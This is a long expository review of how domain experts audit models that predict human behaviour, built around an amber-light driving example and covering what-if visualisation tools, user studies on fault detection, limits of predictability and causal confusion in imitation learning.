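The model learned to copy what players do, and its training didn't reward it for preventing goals. To recommend a movement, an analyst also needs a way to judge the result, such as the estimated probability of a goal. That estimate can be wrong even if the ghost is a good prediction, so the analyst needs to check the two separately.

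Experts can judge recommendations directly. In a football what-if analysis by Stein and colleagues, three experts agreed with 83% of the movements the system suggested. Their agreement is evidence that the suggestions seemed reasonable to them, but it doesn't show that players would have moved that way or that the movements would have led to better results.

The model's 0.70 for "stop" means that about 70% of drivers would have stopped, not that this driver should have. With a van close behind, an instructor might think continuing was safer and still agree with that estimate. An audit form should therefore ask both what most drivers would have done and what this driver should have done. Only the first answer can be compared with the model's probability.

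### Comparing groups of similar sequences

The fourth comparison uses many cases at once. *VIME* (Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for exploring models of behaviour that unfolds over several steps. Its main display is a Sankey diagram, in which bands join columns of blocks. Each column stands for one feature at one time, such as a car's speed on entering a junction, and each block for a value or range of values. The width of a band shows the share of sequences that go from one block to the next.

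The user builds a "what-if" scenario by choosing features, zooming in on certain time steps and clicking blocks to keep only the sequences that pass through them. For example, a user could keep only cars that go straight on at traffic lights and stop just before leaving the junction. One tab shows the matching recordings and another shows sequences generated by the model. Filters set in either tab apply to both. The tool displays a warning when there are too few sequences for a reliable estimate.

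Das Antar and colleagues tested it with two existing models.

| | Driving model | Multiple sclerosis model |
|---|---|---|
| People recorded | 26 drivers | 107 patients |
| Sequences | 23,988 | 693 |
| Time steps | 4 positions around a junction | 5 times of day |
| Output | Aggressive driving or not | Physical functioning at the end of the day |
| Performance | About 85% accuracy | AUC of 0.78 for the legs and 0.85 for the arms |

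The driving data labelled people as aggressive if they had a past traffic violation, so they counted as aggressive at every junction, however gently they drove through it.

In the scenario where cars stop before leaving the junction, the model linked 93% of the stops to drivers with past violations, which matched what driving instructors had said about aggressive driving. But the model also gave a 2.9% probability to cars slowing from over 50 mph to a stop within two seconds, which Das Antar and colleagues call physically impossible. It would take an average deceleration of more than 11 m/s², beyond what most cars can manage. The data tab contained only 15 recordings of cars stopping at that point, so the model had few examples to learn from.

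The multiple sclerosis model produced a similar pattern, but the researchers judged it differently. Only 15 recordings began with high fatigue, and all ended with low or medium leg function. The model also generated days that began with high fatigue and ended with high leg function. Das Antar and colleagues considered this correct, because some people with the disease can stay active despite feeling tired. In both cases the model generated behaviour that was not in the recordings, and the researchers needed knowledge of cars and of the disease to decide which result was a fault.

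The researchers evaluated VIME against Google's What-If Tool, which lets users edit individual cases and see how the prediction changes. They adapted that tool to sequences by loading the data for every time step and adding Shapley values for each one. The 14 participants, whom the paper calls machine-learning engineers, were graduate students with training in machine learning, recruited through a computer science mailing list. Eight examined the multiple sclerosis model and six the driving model, and none had specialist knowledge of either domain.

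Each participant first recreated a set scenario with both tools, in an order that varied between participants, then chose one tool to explore scenarios of their own. With VIME, participants noticed the impossible braking and saw that the recordings contained no such case. One pointed out that the driving model received no information about the colour of the traffic light, so it couldn't tell a stop at green from a stop at red. For the same reason, an instructor couldn't use that model to study drivers at amber lights.

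The What-If Tool's main chart related only two features at a time, which made long sequences hard to follow. Participants also had to rebuild their scenario when they switched between kinds of explanation, and one participant found that the Shapley values seemed to contradict another chart. But the What-If Tool was better for inspecting a single case, because users could click on it directly. In VIME they had to keep adding filters until only one sequence was left, which would immediately hinder an auditor who starts from one disagreement.

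Twelve of the 14 participants chose VIME for the second task, and one of the other two later asked to switch to it. The researchers didn't count the real faults people found with each tool, so the result shows preference, not accuracy. The participants also lacked domain knowledge. One thought the model's forecasts for older patients made sense but recommended asking a clinician to check them.

Comparing groups can also test the flipped amber-light prediction against real drivers. Suppose the recordings contain 100 approaches with the same speed and distance but no braking ahead. If the model's 0.20 probability of stopping is right, about 20 of those drivers should have stopped. If 60 did, the model is wrong about drivers in that situation, even though the rerun correctly showed how its prediction depends on the lead car. Even if about 20 stopped, that wouldn't prove that brake lights cause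 drivers to stop, because lead cars may brake more often in heavy traffic, where drivers have other reasons to stop.

### Events that the recording can't contain

Changing one thing in a recorded scene usually leaves the rest unchanged, even though other people would have reacted. In Le and colleagues' simulations, the attackers and the ball follow their recorded paths whatever the ghosts do. If a ghost had blocked the pass that led to the goal, the real attacker would probably have passed elsewhere. The expected-goals estimate also can't reflect a ghost preventing a shot altogether, because every sequence they evaluated had ended in a shot.

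For 6,020 shots from a whole season, this method gives an estimate of 474 goals conceded by league-average ghosts, compared with the 494 that real teams conceded. If the shots were independent, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 21 goals, so the gap of 20 isn't clear evidence that the ghosts defended better. A fairer comparison would use estimated goals for the real defenders too, because the actual total also depends on luck.

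*NFL step-and-turn* (2026) identifies the same problem in American football. Its model generates alternative movements for the player carrying the ball. The paper notes that simulating a whole run would also require modelling how the other players move and well-calibrated tackle probabilities. Adding these models makes the alternative more realistic but also gives the analyst more predictions to check.

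Edited situations can also be impossible. If the amber-light model received two seconds of history, switching off the lead car's brakes in only the last frame would show the car slowing down and then suddenly not braking. The instructor would also have to change the car's speed and distance from the driver throughout the clip. It is safer to find a real approach in which the lead car didn't brake, though that approach will differ from the original in other ways.

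Even a realistic alternative has no recorded outcome. The log shows that the driver continued and cleared the junction, but not whether the van would have stopped in time if the driver had braked. The instructor can look up other drivers who braked with a van close behind, but they may have braked because they could see it was already slowing.

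## How well do domain experts find model faults with these views?

A direct test would ask two groups of domain experts to find known faults in a behaviour model, one group with replays and importance scores and one without, and compare how many faults each group found. None of the studies below does all of this, but two come close. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, gave people importance maps alongside a game they could step through, but didn't ask them to look for faults. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, asked people to find known faults in a replayed game, but explained the agent with a tree of its forecasts instead of importance scores. Both studies examined an agent's own decisions, not a separate model's predictions of an agent.

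### Working experts in 2026

Two studies from 2026 involved experts, but neither measured how many faults the experts found. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool built with the UK's National Crime Agency. Its model estimates the probability that the same person committed two sexual offences. An analyst chooses one crime, and the tool ranks others by that probability. Each ranked crime has five coloured cells beside it, one for each main feature, such as the distance between the two locations. A stronger colour means the feature contributed more to the probability. The analyst can also open a matrix, independent of the model, that shows what the offender did in each crime. This is quite different from auditing a behaviour-prediction model, because the tool links past crimes instead of predicting a next action and has no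 replay view.

Six analysts used the tool on real crimes in 16 sessions while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. They looked most often at the case number, which they needed to find the crime in other databases, and then at geographical proximity and similarity of method. They stopped checking the overall probabilities partway down the list but kept looking at these two features. Woodhams and colleagues think the explanations fit the analysts' priorities, since the same two features contributed most to the predictions. But analysts also know these features best from their usual work, so they might have looked at them even without the coloured explanations. Eye-tracking also can't show what the analysts concluded from a cell.

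The mouse clicks are better evidence that the analysts checked the model. Analysts opened the matrix at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions, though one analyst opened it only once in each of two sessions. They usually opened it to compare a single crime with the one under investigation, so they were testing the model's suggestions against evidence that didn't come from the model.

Each list contained at least one crime known to be linked, but the study didn't measure whether the analysts identified it. A separate chart for comparing crimes accidentally displayed incorrect data, and participants pointed this out. The error was in the chart, not in the model's predictions, and the paper doesn't say how many participants noticed it, so the episode shows only that experts can catch this kind of error.

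The other study, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), showed experts a graph of how the numbers of different units in a strategy game affect one another when a trained agent plays. The software estimates these effects from replayed games. Participants considered the tool useful for inspecting the agent's overall strategy, but they could hold that opinion without having found any faults in the agent.

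### Liking a tool, understanding a model and finding its faults

User studies measure at least four outcomes that readers can easily confuse.

| Outcome | Typical measure | Example at the amber light |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Ratings, or a choice between tools | The instructor would rather use this display than another |
| Felt understanding | Agreement with a statement such as "I understand this prediction" | The instructor feels that the 0.70 makes sense |
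| Predicting the model | Share of the model's outputs that the person forecasts correctly | The instructor can say that the model would predict "continue" if the lead car weren't braking |
| Fault detection | Share of known faults that the person finds | The instructor notices that the model has no information about the van |

Success on one outcome, such as user preference, doesn't guarantee success on another, such as finding faults. Most participants preferred VIME to the What-If Tool, but nobody counted the faults they found with each. Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to the display. In the crime-linkage study, they increased from session to session although the tool stayed the same, probably because the analysts were getting used to it.

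Anderson and colleagues' experiment shows how understanding and prediction can come apart. They recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course and weren't majoring in computer science. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decisions. Before each decision, they predicted the agent's choice. They then saw what it did, with one of four kinds of explanation:

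- **None:** only the game and the score.
- **Importance maps:** pictures of how much each object's properties, such as its health, affected the agent's estimates. The software altered a property and measured how much the estimate changed.
- **Reward bars:** the points the agent expected to gain or lose in future, divided by type, such as damage to friendly forts.
- **Both:** the maps and the bars together.

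At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded their answers. Students who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. Across all four groups, the reward bars had a statistically significant benefit. The evidence that the importance maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086, above the usual 0.05 threshold).

The explanations didn't reliably help with prediction, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At three of those decisions, students with both explanations predicted worst and students with no explanations predicted best. Some students with both tried to take everything into account, while those with none could use a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", which happened to work. Students with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups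 combined.

The agent also had a real fault. It predicted large penalties for attacking its own side, even though it hardly ever did so. During training it had sometimes moved at random and hit friendly units, and its estimates still allowed for those accidents after the random moves had stopped. Only eight students mentioned this fault, all of whom had seen the reward bars. Others may have noticed it without saying so, since nobody had asked them to report faults.

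None of the students who saw only importance maps mentioned the fault. This makes sense because an importance map shows what an estimate depends on, not whether it is too high or too low. The maps did seem to help students notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, since 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen the maps.

### Tests with known faults

To measure how well experts find faults, researchers need to know which faults the model has. Suppose an instructor says that the amber-light model relies too heavily on brake lights. Researchers can't mark that answer right or wrong unless they know whether it does, and an ordinary audit doesn't reveal the faults that the instructor missed. Researchers can avoid both problems by seeding faults, which means deliberately building them into a model. They can then calculate recall, the share of the faults that people find,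 and precision, the share of people's reports that describe a real fault. Seeded faults are therefore the strongest test of whether a view helps.

A researcher could make a copy of the amber-light model that ignores whether the lead car is braking by averaging over both possibilities. At the same distance and speed, the copy gives "stop" a probability of 0.30, so it predicts "continue", which is what the driver did. An instructor who inspects only disagreements would therefore never open this clip. The feature-importance view would give the lead car a score of zero, with −0.125 for distance and −0.075 for speed. The zero would look wrong only to someone who expects a braking car ahead to matter.

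A version of the model without the fault is useful for comparison, because an expert who reports the same problem in both versions hasn't detected the fault. Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison with their image classifiers. The trigger-event study with ASQ-IT also used a deliberate fault, but only 13 people took part.

Khanna and colleagues ran a larger test with 65 people who had played real-time strategy games but had never taken an AI or machine learning class. They took faults that had arisen naturally in a trained agent, confirmed them, and exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice. The agent played the same two-lane game that Tabatabai and colleagues used to demonstrate their interface.

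There were ten faults, five at each of two decisions. Half were in the agent's forecasts of the next game state. One forecast included two Immortals, although the only building that could produce them makes one per round. The other half were in the agent's outcome estimates. In one, buying two Marines instead of one reduced the estimated chance of winning from over 99% to 0.1%.

All participants watched the same replay, predicted the agent's purchases and searched the same tree of forecasts for problems. One group also followed an after-action review, in which they explained why they thought the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, and answered similar questions about each problem they found. This group could label the problems, and had to finish one branch of the tree before moving to another.

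| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The review group did better on each of the ten faults, and its recall was similar for faulty forecasts (26%) and faulty outcome estimates (21%). Judging by recall, the review group found about three times as many faults. The paper describes this group as almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

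The experiment doesn't show which part of the review helped. The review group also spent more time on the task, which may account for some of the benefit. But the results suggest that giving people an explanation isn't enough. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues argue in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that without a rigorous process, assessments of the same agent can vary simply because people go about them differently. Success varied widely when reviewers explored the agent however they liked, according to Oregon State University, where the research took place.

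Even with the review, participants missed more than three quarters of the faults. The two-hour sessions were probably too short, as Khanna and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring may partly explain the low precision, because it would count a report of a real problem outside the list of ten as a false alarm.

In other ways the task was easier than a real audit. The researchers had told participants that the agent would lose, and chose the two decisions because they contained faults. As Tabatabai and colleagues point out, real users must also work out which decisions to examine. Many of the faults broke the rules of the game, so a player could recognise them as impossible. If a behaviour model gives "stop" a probability of 0.70 when it should be 0.50, the error breaks no rule and can't be detected from one replay.

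In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) seeded a different kind of fault. They trained a neural network to play a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 9×4 board, then made five worse copies by adding random noise to one layer of the network. They established the true ranking of the six agents by running a large tournament between them.

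Ten members of the public watched the six agents play and tried to rank them from best to worst. They could step through each game and see charts of how highly an agent had rated each square. Two people ranked all six correctly. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in the right position, compared with one for random guessing. They were best at identifying the strongest and weakest agents, and had most trouble with the third and fourth, which were almost evenly matched. The third won 526 of the 1,000 games they played against each other.

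This study resembles an audit less than Khanna and colleagues' experiment does, because participants had to decide which agents were worse, not what was wrong with them. They could also see who won each game. No comparison group had only the replays, so we can't tell from this study how much the charts contributed.

### What domain knowledge adds

People with domain knowledge can find some faults without any training in AI. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, participants found faults by checking the agent's forecasts against the rules of the game. One noticed that the number of Marines didn't add up, and another that a damaged base had returned to full health. Participants who labelled problems using concepts from the game, concepts from AI or arithmetic tended to score higher. But everyone had experience of such games, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people without it would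 have done.

Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, observed a difference. They built SuRE, a tool that describes a model's predictions with if-then rules, and asked seven bank employees to use it to explore a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All seven had a data science background, but some knew more about lending than others. The study had no replay, no comparison condition and no measure of accuracy.

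Participants with more domain knowledge usually started with a hunch and used the tool to check it. One who had worked with financial data for several years picked a feature they already considered important and looked at how it affected the predictions. Participants with less domain knowledge followed whatever stood out on the screen. Yuan and colleagues therefore warn that testing a tool only on people without domain knowledge can mislead researchers about how it will be used. The same concern applies to the evaluation of VIME.

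Experts who start from a hunch look for faults they already suspect and can miss others. An instructor who worries about vans might check every clip with a van close behind but never check how the model handles wet roads. The instructor could reduce this risk by also checking some clips chosen at random.

Experts may also miss faults that involve several inputs at once. Yuan and colleagues' participants almost never reasoned about more than two conditions together, although the tool displayed longer rules. A fault in the amber-light model that appears only when the distance is short, the speed is high and the lead car is braking would involve three. The participants could probably read the display, since 24 students with experience of machine learning answered 97% of questions about a similar one correctly in a separate test.

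Yuan and colleagues categorized the bank employees' 53 questions and found that only three were about what leads the model to make mistakes. The participants' task was to describe how the model behaved, and the rules were designed to reproduce its predictions, not to explain its errors. People given a general tool and a general task may not look for faults unless asked to.

In *VMS*, He, Raj and colleagues (2024) gave medical participants a more specific task with right and wrong answers. The 16 participants compared four models that predict how long patients will stay in intensive care, and chose which to use. The display combined SHAP values for hundreds of features with the prediction errors for individual patients. Participants worked with a small set of patients, but tended to choose the models that also performed better on larger datasets.

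This suggests that people with medical knowledge can make sensible choices between models. But the display also showed the errors, so the SHAP values may not have been the reason for those choices. Choosing the best of four models is also different from finding its faults, because all four may share a fault. The study did not use replay, and the models predicted the length of a stay rather than a next action.

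Evidence of how well domain experts find model faults with these views is uncommon. He et al. reviewed 16 earlier systems for comparing models and found that only four were designed for the people who would use the models. Only four had been tested in a formal user study, and most of the others relied on case studies or interviews.

### When expertise misleads

Experts may judge a model by how closely it matches their own habits. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials with 35 working air traffic controllers in total (36 elsewhere in the paper). The researchers first recorded how each controller kept aircraft apart in a simulator, then used the recordings to train a system that suggests solutions. The trials are therefore relevant to behaviour models, although the system gave advice rather than forecasts.

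The researchers then varied the suggestions and how they were displayed. The suggestions followed the individual controller's own style, the group's average style, or a solution that the system rated best. The display showed the suggested route as a basic line, either alone, with a diagram of the possible solutions, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

Controllers responded more positively when a suggestion kept aircraft about as far apart as they themselves preferred. Matching the group's average style had no such benefit. More explanation had no overall effect, but it made the suggested distance easier to compare with their own preference, so it could make controllers more or less willing to accept a suggestion.

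Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that controllers don't need an explanation as long as the system does the right thing. But the trials measured how controllers responded to suggestions, not whether they could find faults. A controller with a poor habit might accept advice that matched it. In an audit, a driving instructor who always brakes at amber lights might likewise approve of a model that overestimates how often other drivers stop.

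An expert can also start with the right answer and then persuade themselves to abandon it. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) reports an experiment in which 11 physicians and three medical students looked at recordings of single heartbeats with a model that classified each as normal or as one of three kinds of abnormal beat. The model didn't predict what the heart would do next, and the display had no replay of the surrounding heartbeats.

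Each participant used three displays. The first highlighted the parts of the recording that were most important to the model, according to LIME. The second showed the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data, with their labels. Participants used these two in random order. The third display, which always came last, added an editor for stretching the signal or changing its height and rerunning the model. With each display, participants examined 12 heartbeats, four of which the model had misclassified.

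| | Importance scores | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown importance scores, participants agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with correct ones. The researchers saw them rationalise these mistakes. Some went back on their first assessment and searched the recording for anything that would justify the model's answer. When shown examples of similar heartbeats, participants could check the prediction against them, and had reason to doubt the model if the examples looked unlike the patient's heartbeat or had conflicting labels.

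The percentages are imprecise because each participant saw only four wrong predictions with each display. The researchers had also told participants that the model was very accurate overall, which may have encouraged them to trust it. No group saw the predictions without an explanation, so participants might have deferred to the model just as often without the importance scores.

When shown the similar heartbeats, participants often wanted more information about the signal or the patient rather than rejecting a wrong prediction outright. Their lower agreement with wrong predictions therefore isn't quite the same as detecting faults. Wanting more information may still be a good response in practice, since it stops them from acting on a wrong prediction.

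The same thing could happen at the amber light. Suppose an instructor expects the driver to continue because of the van close behind. The instructor then sees that the model predicted "stop", with a long bar for the lead car, and decides that the brake lights were decisive after all. The instructor would then not report that the model lacked information about the van. Writing down the forecast and the reason for it before seeing the model's prediction would keep the van on record.

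## Is the model wrong, or the data, or the agent?

An instructor who has found a disagreement and noted what seems odd about it still doesn't know the cause. A fault in the model is only one possible cause, and the same clip can involve several.

| Possible cause | What an expert might notice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong or misaligned in time | The video contradicts the log, or many predictions are early or late by the same amount | Relabel a sample from the video, or shift the log's clock and see whether the disagreements disappear together |
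| The model learned a wrong relation | Similar disagreements recur when one input has a certain value | Change that input and rerun the model, then compare the result with real cases of that kind |
| The model lacked information that the agent had | The video shows something relevant that isn't among the inputs | Add the information, retrain, and see whether predictions improve on new cases |
| The model had information that the agent lacked | Something blocked the agent's view, or the agent was looking elsewhere | Compare cases in which agents could and couldn't see it |
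| The agent chose a less likely but normal option | The replay shows nothing unusual, and the action had a moderate probability | Check whether the action is about as common in similar cases as the model predicts |
| The agent made a mistake | The agent tries to undo the action, or clearly had a better option | Judge the action by a standard that doesn't come from the model |
| Behaviour has changed since training | Disagreements become more common after a certain date | Compare older and newer cases, then retrain on newer ones and test on later ones |

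Checking the record first makes sense because the other tests rely on it. For example, if the log's timestamp for the amber light is half a second late, drivers will seem to react before the light changes. The model will also receive early signs of braking it shouldn't have yet.

The expert needs an independent standard to identify an agent's mistake, since otherwise any unlikely action could be counted as one. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018) counted how many of the votes its model mispredicted were inconsistent or dominated. A vote is dominated if the voter had an alternative that was never worse and sometimes better. Such votes are plausible mistakes, so failing to predict them isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Most of the prediction errors came from a small group of people, who may have followed a different rule or been hard for any model to predict.

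Missing information is harder to test for when nobody knows what is missing. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers a test for decisions with known outcomes. It pairs cases with nearly identical recorded inputs and randomly swaps the two decisions in each pair. If the decisions depended only on the recorded inputs and random variation, swapping should barely change how well they fit the outcomes. If the real decisions fit better than 990 out of 1,000 swapped versions, the people probably knew something that wasn't recorded.

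Alur and colleagues applied this test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from a standard risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. The test needs an outcome that shows which decision was right, and the amber-light log has none. It also applies to a set of decisions, so it can't show whether a particular driver knew something the model didn't.

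### Did the driver see the brake lights?

Suppose the replay of the amber-light case shows a van pulling in ahead of the driver from the next lane and hiding the lead car's brake lights. (This is not the van that may have been close behind.) The model's information about the braking came from a camera above the junction with a clear view. The instructor concludes that the driver continued because they couldn't see the brake lights, so the model had information the driver lacked.

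This is still a hypothesis, because the replay shows where the vehicles were but not what the driver noticed or whether the driver would have stopped with a clear view.

Without the lead car's input, the model predicts "continue", which fits the hypothesis. But it would predict that whether or not the driver saw the lights.

Several other explanations remain. The driver may have seen the lights but judged hard braking too dangerous with a van close behind, or may already have decided to cross when the lead car braked. The driver may have been reacting to the van ahead, which isn't among the model's inputs. The model may overestimate how often drivers stop behind a braking car. Even if the model is right and the view was clear, about 30% of drivers would continue.

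The instructor can test the general idea by comparing similar approaches with and without the obstruction. For example, the recordings might contain 200 approaches at the same distance and speed, each with a braking lead car.

| View of the brake lights | Drivers who stopped | Drivers who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70 | 30 |
| Blocked by a van | 35 | 65 |

The difference of 35 percentage points is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The first row also supports the model's estimate of 0.70 for drivers with a clear view. If about 70 drivers had stopped in each group, the comparison would not have supported the instructor's explanation.

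However, the two groups may differ in other ways. FDOT's *Red-Light Running and Limited Visibility Due to LTV's* (2005), a summary of a driving-simulator project for Florida's transport department, found that people driving behind vans, SUVs and light trucks were more inclined to speed up to stay close to them. Drivers behind a van might therefore continue more often even if they could see everything ahead.

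A better comparison keeps the large vehicle but restores the driver's view. *Larger size vehicles (LSVs) contribution to red light running* (2007) reports an experiment that did this with a traffic signal. Drivers ran more red lights when following a large vehicle that blocked the signal than when following a car. Red-light running fell significantly when the researchers added a second signal on the right side of the road, although the large vehicle was still there. In the amber-light case, researchers could keep the van in the simulated scene but move it sideways just far enough to reveal the brake lights.

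Even if the groups in the table are otherwise alike, the table can't show whether the blocked view made this driver continue. In that case, up to 30 of the 65 drivers who continued with a blocked view would have continued with a clear one too, so the obstruction made the difference for at least 35 of them, or 54%.

Gaze data could help if the car had an eye-tracker running at the time. If the driver looked directly at the lit brake lights before the van covered them, the instructor's explanation becomes much less likely. If the driver was looking at the dashboard throughout, they probably missed the lights, but not because of the van. People can look at something without noticing it, so a glance towards the lights doesn't prove that the driver registered them.

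An interview could reveal reasons that no camera recorded, such as worry about the van behind. The interviewer should first ask what the driver noticed, because showing the replay or mentioning the brake lights could shape the driver's memory. Asking other drivers what they would do provides weaker evidence, because their answers can suggest explanations but don't show what this driver saw. For example, the FHWA, the US government's highway agency, described to focus groups a similar situation in which a driver following another vehicle could stop for an amber light only by braking hard.

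### How predictable can a driver be?

Some disagreements would remain even if the model predicted as well as its inputs allow. Traffic engineers define an indecision zone as the stretch of road where between 10% and 90% of drivers stop when the light turns amber. *Modeling Driver Behavior near Intersections in Hidden Markov Model* reports that this zone ran from 40 to 100 metres before the stop line at one junction in Beijing. If 70% of drivers stop in a given situation and the model can't distinguish them from those who don't, its predicted action can match the observed action at most 70% of the time.

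This limit depends on the information the model receives. *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (2024) found that drivers who approach in similar ways can make different decisions. One driver seldom stopped when the car was within 70 metres of the line, while another was willing to brake at 40 metres.

Suppose half of drivers always stop in the amber-light situation and the other half stop 40% of the time. Overall, 70% stop, so a model that can't distinguish the two groups does best by always predicting "stop", and it is wrong 30% of the time. A model with data on each driver's group does best by predicting "stop" for the first group and "continue" for the second. It is right every time for the first group and 60% of the time for the second, which is 80% overall. A third of the original disagreements therefore came from missing information about the driver, and the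 rest came from variation in what the same driver does.

*VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses a written profile of each driver's past behaviour at amber lights, along with the car's distance, speed and acceleration. In tests on 961 simulator approaches by 20 drivers, it predicted 93.26% of decisions correctly, and averaged 90.22% on drivers excluded from its training. With the profiles, it outperformed a model that used only the car's movements.

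The paper mostly describes the three-second input as coming from before the light changed, but in one place describes it as coming from after. If it came from after, some of the model's correct predictions may be of stops that had already begun.

To estimate how much one person's behaviour varies, researchers need to record the same person in the same situation many times. Under the simulator protocol in *The effects of oral and vaporized cannabis alone*, each participant faces two amber-light dilemmas in each of ten drives. The light changes when the car is 3.5 seconds away, and the driver can safely stop or continue. This timing would suit a study of predictability, but the ten drives aren't simple repeats because of the drug and alcohol conditions. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, used data on nine pairs of drivers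 who repeated each of 11 simulated merges ten times. In one pair, the left driver usually slowed down to avoid a collision but sometimes accelerated.

People look more predictable than they are when they repeat a choice only a few times. A driver who chooses at random between two options will, on average, make the more common choice in about 62% of ten trials, though nobody could expect to predict more than half of those choices correctly.

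Researchers can deal with this by calculating two estimates, as *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) does for people's judgements of faces. The higher estimate compares each person's answers with an average that includes those answers, and the lower one uses an average that leaves them out. For repeated amber lights, an analyst could similarly predict each decision from all ten decisions, then from only the other nine.

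The limit also varies between situations. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) studied a task in which people made either one or six choices. Models fitted to each person predicted 79.9% of choices in the shorter version and 73.7% in the longer one. Applying a single limit to a whole recording could therefore make a model look worse than it is in some situations and better in others.

### What it means to close 96% of the gap

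Researchers sometimes report how close a model comes to the limit. BEAST-GB, described by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, predicts choices between gambles. It feeds the predictions and component ideas of a psychological theory, BEAST, into a machine learning model. The researchers measure its performance with a score called completeness:

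completeness = (E_random − E_model) / (E_random − E_irreducible)

Each E is a mean squared error. E_random is the error from random guessing, and E_irreducible is the error that would remain for a perfect model. A score of 0% means the model does no better than guessing, and 100% means it does as well as the perfect model.

The scores below come from the preprint of the same title, first posted in 2019 and later revised to include BEAST-GB.

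| Test data | BEAST alone | BEAST-GB |
|---|---|---|
| CPC18, a prediction competition | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Choices13k, the largest public dataset of its kind | 65.8% | 96.2% |
| HAB22, a collection of 15 sets of experiments | 36% | 94.8% |

The often-quoted 96% is therefore correct for Choices13k, but it doesn't mean that BEAST-GB correctly predicts 96% of choices. The model predicts the proportion of people who choose each gamble. The researchers estimate the irreducible error by calculating how much an observed proportion would vary by chance in a sample of the same size.

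Predicting how often drivers stop at an amber light is different from predicting whether one driver will stop. If 70% of drivers stop, a model that always gives "stop" a probability of 0.50 has a mean squared error of 0.25 for individual drivers. A model that gives exactly 0.70 has an error of 0.21, the lowest possible without information that distinguishes one driver from another. Its predicted action still differs from the observed action for 30% of drivers.

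People's choices can also change as they learn. Participants in CPC18 made 25 choices in each task and saw the results from the sixth choice onwards, so their later choices weren't simple repeats of earlier ones. A new setting also affects how well a model predicts. When the researchers trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the HAB22 sets and tested it on the remaining one, its completeness averaged 85.3%. An auditor who finds more disagreements at a new junction should therefore consider whether drivers there behave differently before concluding that the model was always faulty.

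### When a model learns from a by-product of the action

A model can also agree with most observed actions because it has learned a wrong relation. In causal confusion, a model trained to imitate actions relies on something that accompanies an action instead of on the action's cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that receives images of the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings well because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. But when the model drives the car, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it may fail to brake for a pedestrian.

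More information can make a model trained to imitate people perform worse when it acts. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment that compared two versions of a model, one with access to the car's past positions and one without. The version with this history predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when the models drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other.

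A dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes is a useful input for a model that only has to forecast the next tenth of a second. It becomes a problem when someone needs a forecast before braking starts, or lets the model run freely. In a replay, the predicted probability of "stop" typically rises only after the driver has begun to brake. An analyst can test for this problem by switching off the light in the input while leaving the road unchanged. If the prediction changes to "continue", the model relies on the light.

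de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset contains the real causes. They can run the different versions and compare their rewards, or ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the versions disagree most. For the amber-light model, three inputs give eight subsets. With images, the number of subsets becomes unmanageable. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns which inputs matter as part of training, but notes that its encoded images contain 512 × 15 × 20 values, far too many to try every combination.

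Other remedies use knowledge of what causes the confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets models that repeat the previous action, using only recorded data. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting situation to find misleading inputs and hide them from the model, but its experiments covered only two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to guide the model's attention.

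Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, let the teacher tell the robot what matters in a task. In their example, a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. Locating either object is enough to succeed in every demonstration, so the robot may learn to rely on the bowl and fail when someone moves it. They show with a linear model that, when inputs are correlated in this way, infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce the demonstrated actions exactly, so more demonstrations with the same arrangement don't help.

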